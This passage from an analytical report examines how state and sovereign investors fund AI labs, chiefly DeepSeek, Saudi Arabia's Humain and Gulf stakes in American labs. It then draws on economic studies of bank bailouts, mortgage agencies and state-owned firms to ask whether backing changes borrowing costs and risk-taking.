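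The Chinese state fund's $150 million, about 1 billion yuan, would buy only 0.3% of DeepSeek at the price in Korrun's filing. CIW stresses that the fund is the only outside investor with a vote, but Liang can outvote it on anything, and reports of the deal mention no veto. Any influence the fund has comes from representing the Chinese government, not from its shares.

### The October round

DeepSeek began raising money again in July. Within weeks Liang suspended the talks, partly because he was angry that remarks attributed to him at an investor meeting had gone viral (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). When the talks resumed, the size of the round doubled from 50 billion to 100 billion yuan in half a month, while the valuation before the new money stayed at about 500 billion yuan (The Standard, *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan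 as valuation holds steady*).

A seller facing that much demand could normally charge more. At a pre-money valuation of 700 billion yuan, DeepSeek could have raised the final 105.5 billion by selling a 13% stake instead of about 17%. Liang apparently cared about something besides price, perhaps a wide group of industrial partners.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
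| Value after the round | About 351 billion yuan ($52 billion) | About 611 billion yuan ($91 billion) |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| Largest outside investors | Tencent, 10 billion; CATL, 5 billion | Tencent and CATL, 10 billion each |
| Best evidence | Two investors' stock-exchange filings | Company registry, plus press reports of the amounts |

DeepSeek has not disclosed the October terms either. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found in registry records that a new partnership held 17.3% of the company. The registry doesn't give the amount raised, which comes from press reports. Dividing 105.5 billion by 17.3% gives the 611 billion in the table, which falls between the two published valuations, Yicai Global's 615.5 billion and the 607.8 billion in UDN's *AI造富 DeepSeek梁文鋒身價1.8兆元*.

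The 27% figure is less certain. It comes from The Information, as relayed by World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. It is plausible because the registry shows that China Mobile and the broker CITIC Securities alone hold 15.3% of the new partnership, and that China Telecom and an arm of China Life are also members. But these companies have their own business interests. CITIC Securities, for example, is investing 8 billion yuan and also preparing DeepSeek's stock-market listing.

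The additional state money came with almost no additional control. All 31 new investors entered through the partnership, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. Liang owns 99% of the company that runs the partnership, and ITHome estimates his total stake in DeepSeek at about 67%. State investors from both rounds together own about 5%, nearly all of it non-voting. Some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the partnership structure, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*.

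### What a state shareholder may add

Banks and other investors could take a state fund's investment as a sign that the government wants a company to succeed. Fortune (2026) reports that state-backed money anchors some of China's biggest AI rounds and that private investors join them. Showing that they join because of the state is much harder. DeepSeek's valuation rose fivefold in April and May, when reports said the national AI fund was leading the round, but DeepSeek also released its V4 model on 24 April. The fund then cut its investment to 2% of the total, and the round still closed at more than $50 billion, so private investors evidently didn't need the fund to put in much. No report connects the fund's stake to a bank loan.

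Local governments have helped other labs. Zhipu, a Beijing lab also called Z.ai, raised 3 billion yuan in December 2024 from investors including the state-backed Zhongguancun Science City, and more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors including a fund owned by the city of Hangzhou. HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, relaying Reuters, reported that Zhipu would use the Hangzhou money partly to serve businesses in the surrounding region, so the city got more than shares for its investment. DeepSeek might receive similar help now that it has a national backer, but that is a guess.

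Chips could be worth more to DeepSeek than cash. According to leaked minutes of Liang's May meeting with investors, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 AI chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that larger internet companies got more. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the minutes are genuine. If they are, Huawei was supplying DeepSeek before the state fund's investment closed, and DeepSeek's status as a national champion had not given it first priority. The chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory maker ChangXin reportedly invested in the October round. They may favour DeepSeek when supplies are short, though nobody has reported a contract that obliges them to.

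The state could also make it easier for DeepSeek to go public. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare for a listing on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market, according to Business Standard's *China's DeepSeek taps CITIC Securities for domestic IPO* (2026). The company plans to apply around the end of 2026 and list in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek preparing for IPO filing as soon as end-2026*. Regulators have not yet ruled on an application, so any favourable treatment is still speculation.

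### What it may cost

The same regulators could delay the listing if DeepSeek displeased them, even if the state owned no shares. That threat would matter to Liang, who wants to use the proceeds to help keep staff, and to investors who can't otherwise sell for five years.

DeepSeek also does things that suit government policy more than its own finances. According to the leaked minutes, Liang said it buys Huawei chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, since it can "acquire some noncompliant chips" elsewhere. If so, DeepSeek bears some of the cost of Beijing's goal of technological self-sufficiency. But it had been helping Huawei for about a year before the state invested, so the investment can't be why it began doing so.

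The stake might instead make it harder for DeepSeek to change course. Beijing wants AI to be cheap and widely available, as The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China's bid to flood the world with cheap AI* describes. DeepSeek fits that aim by releasing its models for anyone to download, and Liang had promised investors he would keep doing so. If he later wanted to keep a model private to earn more from it, he might now have to persuade the government as well.

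State ownership gives foreign politicians another reason to distrust DeepSeek. By mid-June, Washington was considering blacklisting the company but had delayed doing so, according to a headline on DIGITIMES, the news site that published Li's (2026) article on the first round, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. A blacklisting could hurt DeepSeek's main source of income, which appears to be selling online access to its models. American companies could still download the models and run them on their own computers, but DeepSeek earns nothing when they do.

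### Is Chinese state capital cheap?

State and private investors apparently paid the same price to invest in DeepSeek in October. Tencent put in 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of the partnership, and China Mobile put in 8 billion for 7.6522%, so both paid about 1.05 billion yuan per percentage point. In June the national fund got votes and the right to sell, so its terms were more demanding than Tencent's. This doesn't seem to fit the common claim that Chinese labs have access to cheap state capital, which would mean state investors accepting a lower return or worse terms than private ones.

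DeepSeek's shares look expensive compared with American labs' shares, so it gives up little ownership for each dollar it raises. The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported that DeepSeek's annualised revenue had been below $500 million a few months earlier.

| Lab | Valuation | Revenue | Dollars of value per dollar of revenue |
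|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, June 2026 | $52 billion | Under $0.5 billion a year | More than 100 |
| DeepSeek, October 2026 | $91 billion | About $1 billion a year | About 90 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | About $36 billion expected in 2026 | About 35 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $900 billion | About $45 billion a year | About 20 |

Investors may expect a small lab to grow faster. State money doesn't explain the ratio well, since the ratio was highest in June, when the state supplied 2% of the funding. State shareholders don't guarantee a high valuation either. Zhipu's market value fell from $95 billion in mid-June to about $54 billion in early September, while the valuation of its Beijing rival Moonshot rose from $30 billion to $50 billion.

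DeepSeek's margins in the first seven months of 2026 don't support another version of the claim, that state money lets Chinese labs sell below cost. Its gross margin on sales of access to its models was 82.9%, so running them cost about 17 cents per dollar of sales. Its overall gross margin was 44.6%. It made a net loss of 715 million yuan because of its other costs, so investors were paying for research rather than covering a loss on each sale. DeepSeek then raised its prices in August.

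None of this rules out cheap loans. Chinese state-owned companies often borrow on better terms than private ones, but a lab with 5% state ownership may not get the same treatment. The audited accounts of Zhipu and the Shanghai lab MiniMax, both listed in Hong Kong, would be a better test because they would show subsidised loans and grants.

These sums are small by American standards. DeepSeek's $23 billion is about a fifth of the $107 billion that Anthropic raised in November. The national AI fund's $8.8 billion would cover about six weeks of Anthropic's spending commitments for the coming year.

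DeepSeek may have trouble spending even 156 billion yuan, which would pay for about eight years of computing infrastructure at its early 2026 pace. According to the minutes, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and Huawei's main constraint was how many chips it could produce. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, also reports Liang's view that the entire first round would not pay to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Chip supply therefore seems to be the tighter limit at DeepSeek's present size, but money would become a limit if DeepSeek could buy as many chips as its American rivals.

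### Would Beijing rescue it?

Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", according to the unofficial translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He was explaining why DeepSeek, unlike the American research laboratory Bell Labs, has to earn money. ChinaTalk thinks he was reassuring investors about financial discipline and that the remark shouldn't be taken literally.

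The national fund invested in DeepSeek a few weeks later, but buying shares did not commit it to rescuing the company. If DeepSeek failed, the Chinese government, like the US government, could save the technology and still let the shareholders lose everything. Liang has about 20 billion yuan of his own money at stake, so he has a strong reason to keep the company from failing.

### Commercial pressure and safety

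The partnership protects Liang from investors who want quick profits. Some pushed him to find more ways to charge customers, Mint reported, but they cannot vote him out or sell their stakes. DeepSeek has nevertheless raised prices and expanded its work on AI agents since the first round. It needed income anyway, so investor pressure may not be the reason. A listing would add public shareholders, and Liang said at the May meeting that he could satisfy them and still pursue artificial general intelligence.

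There is much less evidence on safety. ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of such a technology never came up in the four-hour meeting. None of the reported terms, including the state fund's, requires DeepSeek to test its models for dangerous behaviour or publish the results.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's flagship model, V4-Pro, in May 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. The evaluation measured the model's capabilities, not its safety. DeepSeek had also released V4 before the state fund invested, so V4's safety record can't be used to judge the fund's influence. The next major model would be a better test of that influence, if DeepSeek publishes enough about how it checked the model's safety. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the company can't recall one if it finds a serious problem after release.

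## Humain and Gulf state money

State investors own about 5% of DeepSeek. Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, is close to the opposite extreme, because its only two shareholders are state-controlled. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. Since 1 November 2026 PIF has owned 51% and the oil company Saudi Aramco has owned 49%. (Aramco's shares trade on the Saudi stock market, so private investors indirectly own a small part of Humain.)

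Humain mainly builds data centres and rents out computing. It also develops models, including ALLaM, but it is not a frontier lab. In October 2025 Aramco described ALLaM as one of the world's most powerful multimodal Arabic models, a much narrower claim than competing with Claude or GPT. Humain's financing is therefore better evidence about paying for data centres than about paying for frontier research.

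### What the Saudi state has put in

Aramco is paying 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026 towards its 49% stake in Humain, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). It is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets of undisclosed value. The cash alone would value Humain at about 20 billion riyals ($5.4 billion), and the assets should push that higher. But the price is a poor guide to what private shareholders would want, because the Saudi state controls both PIF and Aramco.

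Soon after that deal closed, Humain signed loan agreements worth up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million) with the National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra. Arab News reported what each loan pays for:

- Up to 1.1 billion riyals will buy AI chips that draw about 25 megawatts.
- Up to 1.4 billion riyals will pay for substations, transmission lines and grid connections, designed to serve as much as 1 gigawatt of future computing.

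The chip loan probably covers only part of the bill. Anthropic's Big Sky deal cost about $35 billion per gigawatt, and at that price 25 megawatts would cost about $875 million, three times the loan. Infra wants other investors to pay for much of the rest. The power loan could help attract them, since a data centre is useless without a grid connection.

Humain needs far more than this. Earlier in 2026, two unnamed sources told Reuters that it had hired Goldman Sachs to help arrange at least 20 billion riyals ($5.3 billion) for 2 gigawatts of data centres and chips. At Big Sky's price, 2 gigawatts would cost about $70 billion, so the 20 billion riyals can only be a first instalment unless customers supply their own chips.

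Humain plans to sign up customers first and then borrow against their contracts. According to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), the cloud company Nebius has agreed in principle to take up to 50 megawatts from late 2027, and an unnamed American client has reserved another 50 megawatts of Nvidia chips. Together the two deals would use about 6% of the 1.7 gigawatts Humain wants to have in 2027. Demand may be stronger than these deals indicate. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Semafor in 2025 that the company had sold all the capacity it had built or was building, although he didn't say how much that was.

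Humain is also trying to raise $2.5 billion for a data-centre fund, and Amin wants to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal said a listing would lower the cost of Humain's debt by giving lenders audited accounts and a public record (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). He added that Humain would still have most of its construction spending ahead of it in 2029.

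### Two readings of the Aramco deal

Jesse Marks of Rihla Research & Advisory gave EnterpriseAM two interpretations of Aramco's purchase. In the favourable one, Saudi Arabia is combining its strengths in one company. PIF provides capital, Aramco provides energy and a large industrial customer, and Humain turns these into computing that it can sell abroad. In the cautious one, Humain is struggling to attract private money, so the state is moving the risk from one of its institutions to another without proving that the business works.

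The timing somewhat supports the favourable reading. PIF and Aramco signed a preliminary agreement in October 2025, so the deal wasn't a reaction to lenders' nervousness about AI in autumn 2026. Aramco also plans to use Humain's services in its own operations. A long contract with Aramco would improve Humain's standalone credit quality, and Humain could show it to private lenders.

But all the large sums publicly committed to Humain come from PIF, Aramco and Infra. Davis said that PIF has told its companies to draw less on the state. Replacing PIF's money with Aramco's eases the pressure on PIF, but the Saudi state still carries nearly all the risk. The cautious reading will be hard to rule out until private lenders lend Humain a large amount without a state guarantee.

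Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain also has reason to want outside investors because they could help it get American chips. In July 2026 Washington made it easier for the United Arab Emirates to import them, and the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027 unless it changes its structure. Saudi Arabia has no such arrangement. Soliman thinks that foreign shareholders, and possibly an American majority, would help both companies keep their access. G42 has held early talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. If Soliman is right, full state ownership may make chips harder for Humain to get, and selling shares to Aramco would not change that.

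### No rating and no loan margin

The funding advantage that Humain and its closest Abu Dhabi equivalents, G42 and its data-centre company Khazna, get from state ownership can't be observed. None of the three appears to have a published credit rating. Infra did not disclose the interest rate on its loans, and Khazna borrowed $2.62 billion from two Abu Dhabi banks in 2025, for up to ten years, without announcing the margin. Even a published margin might not have been what an independent lender would charge, because Abu Dhabi state funds are big shareholders in both banks.

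Other Gulf state companies do have ratings, and they show that the advantage could be large or close to zero:

| Company | State owner | Standalone rating at Moody's | Final rating | Uplift in notches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD Ports, a ports operator | Abu Dhabi, through the holding company ADQ | Baa2 | A1 | 4 |
| AviLease, an aircraft lessor | PIF | Baa3 or Baa2 | Baa2 | 0 or 1 |

AD Ports Group (2024) published both of its ratings. AviLease's standalone rating is inferred from Arab News' *PIF's AviLease secures investment-grade ratings from Moody's, Fitch*, in which AviLease's chief executive said Moody's considered the company investment grade on its own.

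If Moody's judged Humain to be ba2 on its own, two notches below investment grade, the same uplift as AviLease would raise it to Ba1 at best, which is still junk. The same uplift as AD Ports would raise it to Baa1. At the long-run average spreads for US companies, the difference in interest between those two ratings is about 1.5 percentage points, or $81 million a year on the 20 billion riyals that Humain is looking for.

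PIF could probably afford to help Humain. In December 2025 it reported ratings of Aa3 from Moody's and A+ from Fitch (PIF, 2025). Its willingness to help is harder to judge. Humain matters more to Saudi Arabia's economic plans than an aircraft lessor does, but PIF is also trying to spend less on its companies. A company can lose routine funding and still expect a rescue, so tighter spending doesn't rule out a rating uplift, but it might make a rating agency more careful. Moody's Ratings' *Abu Dhabi Ports Company PJSC* (2024) made any upgrade of AD Ports conditional on no sign of weaker government support.

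ADQ, the Abu Dhabi holding company, shows how cheaply a state's closest companies can borrow. Its ratings match the Abu Dhabi government's, at Aa2 and AA. In 2025 it borrowed for five years at 0.85 percentage points over the main benchmark for dollar loans, according to EnterpriseAM (2025). Humain would probably pay more, because its business is riskier and the state owns it through one other entity.

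### Gulf stakes in American labs

Gulf states have also bought minority stakes in the labs that do build frontier models:

| Investor | State | Labs | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Not disclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI | Not disclosed |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI | $3 billion |

MGX is an AI investment company that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala set up in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes. Some of MGX's money comes from Abu Dhabi's 2025 surplus, according to Fitch Ratings' *Fitch affirms Abu Dhabi at AA*.

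*Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put MGX's paper profit on Anthropic at about $20 billion, which gives a rough idea of how much it invested. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. Allowing for the new shares sold along the way, money invested at February's valuation of $380 billion had roughly quadrupled by then, so MGX would have needed to invest about $7 billion at that price to make $20 billion. If it had bought everything at the later valuation of $965 billion, it would have needed about $29 billion. Its stake would therefore be between 1.5% and 3% of the company.

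QIA joined three Anthropic rounds that raised $108 billion in total from all investors, according to *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* (Darasha). A person familiar with the first investment told Semafor (*Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round*, 2025) that QIA considered Anthropic a leader in AI for businesses and in writing code, which is an ordinary financial motive.

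Humain wants more than a financial return. It put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX bought the lab, according to Arab News' *UAE debt market to surpass $350bn in 2026*. That was more than the cash Aramco is putting into Humain this year. Humain also has data-centre deals with xAI. Amin has said that Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom.

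None of these investors has enough votes to control a lab. Musk controls SpaceX, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors. Anthropic's founders hold a narrow majority of the votes. A 3% stake in Anthropic would carry about 2% of the vote on general matters, or none if the shares were non-voting. Press accounts of Anthropic's filing don't say which class of shares MGX and QIA hold.

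US law also limits what a foreign state can get with a small stake. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel that can block deals on national-security grounds, can review a minority investment in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to non-public technical information. Its reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it examined these stakes or set conditions. Export controls separately limit Gulf states' ability to acquire large numbers of advanced chips, whether or not a Gulf fund owns shares in a lab.

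### Anthropic's debate over Gulf money

Anthropic at first refused Gulf investment on national-security and moral grounds, Semafor reported, but later changed its mind. Dario Amodei explained the change to employees in a July 2025 memo that WIRED obtained. He argued that the region had more than $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wanted investors to get a financial return but no control. He still opposed building huge AI data centres in the Gulf, because whoever hosts the hardware could use it to gain military power or put pressure on democracies.

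Amodei also acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich dictators, which he called a real downside. He thought Gulf funds might gain some soft power over Anthropic if the company hoped they would invest again, and he expected critics to accuse it of hypocrisy.

The cost of refusing Gulf money depends largely on whether other investors would have replaced it. If they would have invested at a slightly lower valuation, Anthropic could have afforded to refuse. For example, if it had raised February's $30 billion at a valuation of $342 billion instead of $380 billion, it would have sold 8.8% of itself instead of 7.9%. If nobody had replaced the Gulf funds, Anthropic would have had less money for computing while its rivals took the Gulf's. The funds' contributions aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. By November 2026 Anthropic could raise $107 billion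 at once, which makes the Gulf money look less essential, but Amodei could not have counted on that in the summer of 2025.

The moral objection has proved substantial, since a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser has made about $20 billion on paper. There is no public evidence so far that the investment has changed Anthropic's behaviour. The worry about soft power is greatest when a lab needs its next funding round, and November's listing has reduced that need for now. MGX's interests may still conflict with Anthropic's policies. Anthropic has long argued for strict controls on chip exports, while G42, which helped found MGX, needs US government permission to buy chips.

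## What banks, mortgage agencies and state-owned firms show about backing and risk

It is too early to test statistically whether backing makes AI labs take more risk, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and most of their large financings are less than two years old. Economists have far more data on banks, on the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and on firms that governments own or used to own. Lenders charge many of these companies less because they expect a rescue. Guaranteed banks often take more risk and state-owned firms often take less, so the evidence looks contradictory at first.

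### What lenders charge banks they expect a state to rescue

A big bank's creditors lose money only if the bank becomes insolvent and nobody rescues it. The credit spread they want is therefore roughly

$$\text{spread} = p \times L \times (1-\pi)$$

Here *p* is the yearly chance of insolvency, *L* is the share of their money that creditors would lose without a rescue, and *π* is the chance of a rescue.

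*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimates how the chance of a government rescue changed after the 2008 financial crisis, using a model fitted to the accounts of six large US banks and the prices of their debt, shares and share options. Before the crisis, those prices implied only about a 5% chance that the government would let an insolvent bank's creditors take losses. That chance rose to around 10% after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20%, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025).

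A rescue still looked about 87% likely on average, but when the chance of no rescue goes from 5% to 13%, creditors' expected loss becomes 2.6 times as large. That fits the study's main result that, for the same risk of insolvency, the banks paid about 2.7 times as much to borrow from professional investors after the crisis.

The multiple by which the chance of no rescue rose is more reliable than the probabilities themselves. In slides on an earlier version of the paper, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019) explained that they couldn't estimate the chances of rescue before and after the crisis separately, because it is hard to know what creditors would lose without a rescue. If they assumed a 20% chance of rescue after the crisis, the model gave 63% before it. If they assumed zero, it gave 49%. Those figures differ widely from the published ones, but in all three sets of estimates the chance of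 no rescue rises by a factor of between 2 and 2.6. Any single figure for the chance that Washington would rescue OpenAI would be even less reliable, since OpenAI has no bond prices to estimate it from.

Spreads could also have risen because the banks had become riskier. Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, used a model of the US banking system to separate the two explanations. Spreads on large banks' unsecured debt were 34 basis points higher after 2010 than before 2008. Lower expectations of a bailout added 28 points and the banks' weaker businesses added 18, while stricter capital rules lowered spreads by 12.

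The decline may not extend to Europe. Deen and Dimitrov (2026), in *Systemic at Home*, compared the cost of insuring the debt of 32 European banks from 2008 to 2024. For banks with assets worth more than half of their home country's GDP, the cost was about 30% lower than for similar banks, and this percentage discount had not shrunk in recent years. Official designation as globally important made no measurable difference. The discount shrank when the home government's own credit weakened.

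By that standard, no American lab is too big to fail. OpenAI's $665 billion of purchase commitments equal about 2% of US GDP. The finding about weak governments probably applies better to AI labs, because the suppliers that guarantee their leases also depend on AI.

### Who keeps the benefit

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, who can then make new loans. Before 2008, investors believed that the government would cover the two companies' debts if they could not, although no law required it to. Passmore (2003), in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and Value of Government Ambiguity*, tried to work out who gained from this belief.

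Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that the two companies lowered mortgage rates by only about 7 basis points, which saves a homeowner about $140 a year on a $200,000 loan. National Mortgage News reported that Passmore valued the subsidy to the companies' shareholders at $50 billion to $97 billion. In the middle case, shareholders kept about $72 billion, or 52% of the total gains, which implies that everyone else shared about $66 billion.

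Builder's *Faulty Equation* reported that housing analysts attacked the study's assumptions, and the wide range of estimates shows how much the result depends on them. A revised version, Passmore (2005), still found a substantial subsidy. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that a public guarantee for labs would mainly lower AI prices for customers. Labs compete harder than the two mortgage companies did, so more of the benefit should go into lower prices, but chip suppliers and existing shareholders could take much of it first.

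### When a state shareholder lowers the cost of debt

China has the clearest bond-market evidence on state ownership. *The SOE Premium and Government Support in China's Credit Market* (Geng and Pan, 2023) compares the bond spreads of state-owned and private listed companies, adjusting for credit ratings and other differences. Private companies paid an average of 27 basis points more than state-owned ones from 2014 to early 2018, and 113 more from then until mid-2020. The gap peaked at 154 basis points in late 2019. On $10 billion of debt, the average gap rose from $27 million a year in the first period to $113 million in the second.

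The change began with rules in April 2018 that restricted shadow banking, meaning lending outside the regular banks. Companies found it harder to replace bonds that were coming due. In Geng and Pan's model the state is no more willing to help than before, but its help becomes more valuable because a company that can't refinance may default even if its business is sound. A standard measure of default risk that ignored rescues made the private companies look healthier than the state-owned ones, so it couldn't explain why they paid more. When Geng and Pan added the chance of a rescue and the difficulty of refinancing, the unexplained gap fell from 113 basis points to 6. (They told the model that market stress had doubled in 2018, so it doesn't independently explain the timing.)

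The private companies also became less profitable. Before the credit squeeze, their quarterly return on assets was about 0.55 percentage points higher than that of state-owned companies, but that lead then disappeared. Backing can therefore hurt competitors that don't have it. A similar squeeze could favour labs with rich parents or suppliers over equally good labs without them. Musk's comment in October 2026 about debt markets shutting out pure AI companies suggests that one may have begun.

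A small state holding can have the opposite effect on borrowing costs. In *Government ownership and the cost of debt*, Borisova, Fotak and colleagues (2015) studied listed companies in 43 countries and found that those with government shareholders generally had a higher cost of debt. During financial crises, and among companies more likely to get into financial trouble, government ownership was associated with a lower cost of debt.

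The draft that Borisova, Fotak and colleagues (2012) circulated gives the sizes, based on 1,279 bonds from 215 companies:

| Type of company | Normal years | The 2008–2010 crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Any state shareholder, all bonds | 52 basis points higher | 24 lower |
| Foreign state shareholder, junk bonds | 209 higher | 143 higher |

For junk bonds from companies with a domestic state shareholder, spreads were 133 basis points lower in the crisis and 72 lower over the whole period. The draft explains that a state shareholder may make default more likely by pursuing political goals and watching managers less closely, but the hope of a rescue outweighs this when default is a real danger. Lenders would expect less help from a foreign state, which has little political reason to save jobs abroad.

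These are correlations, and governments don't choose companies at random. A state that buys into a struggling firm will appear to have raised the firm's borrowing costs, even if the firm would have paid more anyway. The correlations also differed by type of investor. Large stakes held by sovereign wealth funds were associated with higher spreads in normal years, while larger holdings by central governments were associated with lower spreads in the crisis.

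If these results carried over, a 5% US government stake in OpenAI might leave its borrowing costs unchanged or even raise them in a good year, and lower them in a crash. Qatar's and Abu Dhabi's stakes in Anthropic would do little to reassure lenders at any time. But most companies in the sample were mature, and few had a state shareholder that also decided whether they could sell their main product.

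In *Does Government Ownership Affect the Cost of Debt?*, Borisova and Megginson (2011) found that when governments sold shares in companies, the companies' debt spreads rose by three-quarters of a basis point for each percentage point sold. Cutting the state's stake from 100% to 50% would add about 38 basis points. But fully privatised companies paid less than partly privatised ones, perhaps because lenders disliked not knowing how the sale would end. Lenders to Humain, which is wholly state-controlled and hopes to list by 2029, could face the same uncertainty.

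### What guaranteed banks did with the money

Cheaper debt doesn't prove that a company takes more risk. The best test would be to remove a guarantee and change nothing else. Germany came close to this in 2001, when a lawsuit led to the end of state guarantees for its savings banks. Local governments owned the banks both before and after the change.

*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) matched savings banks with the businesses that borrowed from them. After the reform removed their public guarantee, the banks cut off their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's Z-score, which is higher for companies less likely to go bankrupt, rose by 7.7%, and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. An earlier version of the paper found that the remaining borrowers paid 46 basis points more. None of these changes appeared in a control group of German banks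 that had never had the guarantee.

*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reached the opposite conclusion about the same reform. It found that the savings banks' borrowing costs rose and their charter value, the value of their future profits, fell. The banks then took more risk. A bank that expects high profits has a lot to lose from failure, so a guarantee that raises those profits can make it more careful. A VoxEU column on the study by Gropp and colleagues acknowledged that either effect could be stronger in theory.

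Gropp and colleagues have the more direct evidence, since they could see which borrowers lost their loans. But the reform was gradual. The Landesbanken, larger regional banks that lost the same guarantee, could keep issuing guaranteed bonds until 2005, according to a ZEW summary. Banks with four years to prepare may behave differently from a lab that loses its backer suddenly.

Most labs have no formal state guarantee to lose, so studies of expected rescues may be more relevant. In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) used data on all the rescues and failures they could observe among German banks from 1995 to 2006. To separate the effect of expecting a rescue from the fact that risky banks need more rescues, they used regional politics, which affected whether a bank was rescued but not, they argued, how risky it was. A large increase in the expected chance of a bailout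 (two standard deviations) raised a bank's probability of official distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

In a working paper, Dam and Koetter (2011) found that supervisors' interventions aimed directly at a bank's management reduced moral hazard, that penalties helped somewhat, and that warnings had no effect.

The American bailout that began in 2008 shows that banks can take on extra risk that doesn't show up in their capital ratios. More than 700 firms got help, according to *Did the Bailout Encourage Risk-Taking?* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011). The paper used data on banks' applications to compare banks that got money with applicants that didn't. In the published study, Duchin and Sosyura (2014) found that the rescued banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, mostly within the same broad asset classes. The capital rules treated assets within each class alike, so the banks' official capital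 ratios improved while their risk of default rose.

Slides for *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* report that the rescued banks' beta rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009. A beta of 0.80 means that if the stock market falls by 10%, the bank's shares tend to fall by 8%. The rise in beta is weak evidence by itself, because banks everywhere were in turmoil, but it agrees with the data on loans and securities. The slides also report that risk rose more at banks with weaker governance, measured partly by whether the chief executive also chaired the board.

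A later study of US bailouts from 1980 to 2014, described in Esade's *Risky business*, also found that bailouts encouraged risk-taking and that rescued banks' shares behaved more like lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain.

### What state owners did

Outside banking, state ownership was often associated with less risk-taking. In *The role of state and foreign owners in corporate risk-taking*, Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar (2013) examined 381 newly privatised firms in 57 countries. Firms in which the state kept more of the shares took less risk, and firms with more foreign ownership took more. Economists usually measure such risk by how much a company's profits vary from year to year, so a firm that avoids ambitious projects will look safe even if it is badly run.

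State-owned firms also borrow less than their backing might suggest. *State Ownership and Corporate Leverage around the World* (2022) found that companies' debt rose by about 5 percentage points relative to their assets in the five years after privatisation, or roughly $5 billion for a company with $100 billion of assets. But where state banks were common, large state-owned companies tended to borrow more, which suggests that governments used the banks to fund national champions.

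*Post-Privatization State Ownership and Bank Risk-Taking* (Boubakri, El Ghoul and colleagues, 2019) linked state ownership of privatised banks to more risk-taking, especially during the global financial crisis. The paper attributed this to political goals and to soft budgets, meaning that managers expect the state to cover their losses. Good regulation weakened the effect.

### Why a guarantee and an owner can push in opposite directions

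A guarantor pays for losses without necessarily having any say in what the company does. An owner with control can choose the projects but also loses money if they fail. Suppose a company has $20 billion of its own money and $80 billion of guaranteed debt. It can take a safe project that earns $5 billion, or a gamble with an even chance of earning $40 billion or losing $60 billion:

| Who decides | If the gamble works | If it fails | Average | Better choice |
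|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private shareholders with guaranteed debt | +$40 billion | -$20 billion | +$10 billion | The gamble |
| A state that owns the company and guarantees its debt | +$40 billion | -$60 billion | -$10 billion | The safe project |

The gamble loses money on average, but private shareholders can lose only their $20 billion. If the gamble fails, the guarantor pays the other $40 billion. As in the option model, the gamble would no longer appeal to shareholders if lenders had no guarantee and charged for the risk.

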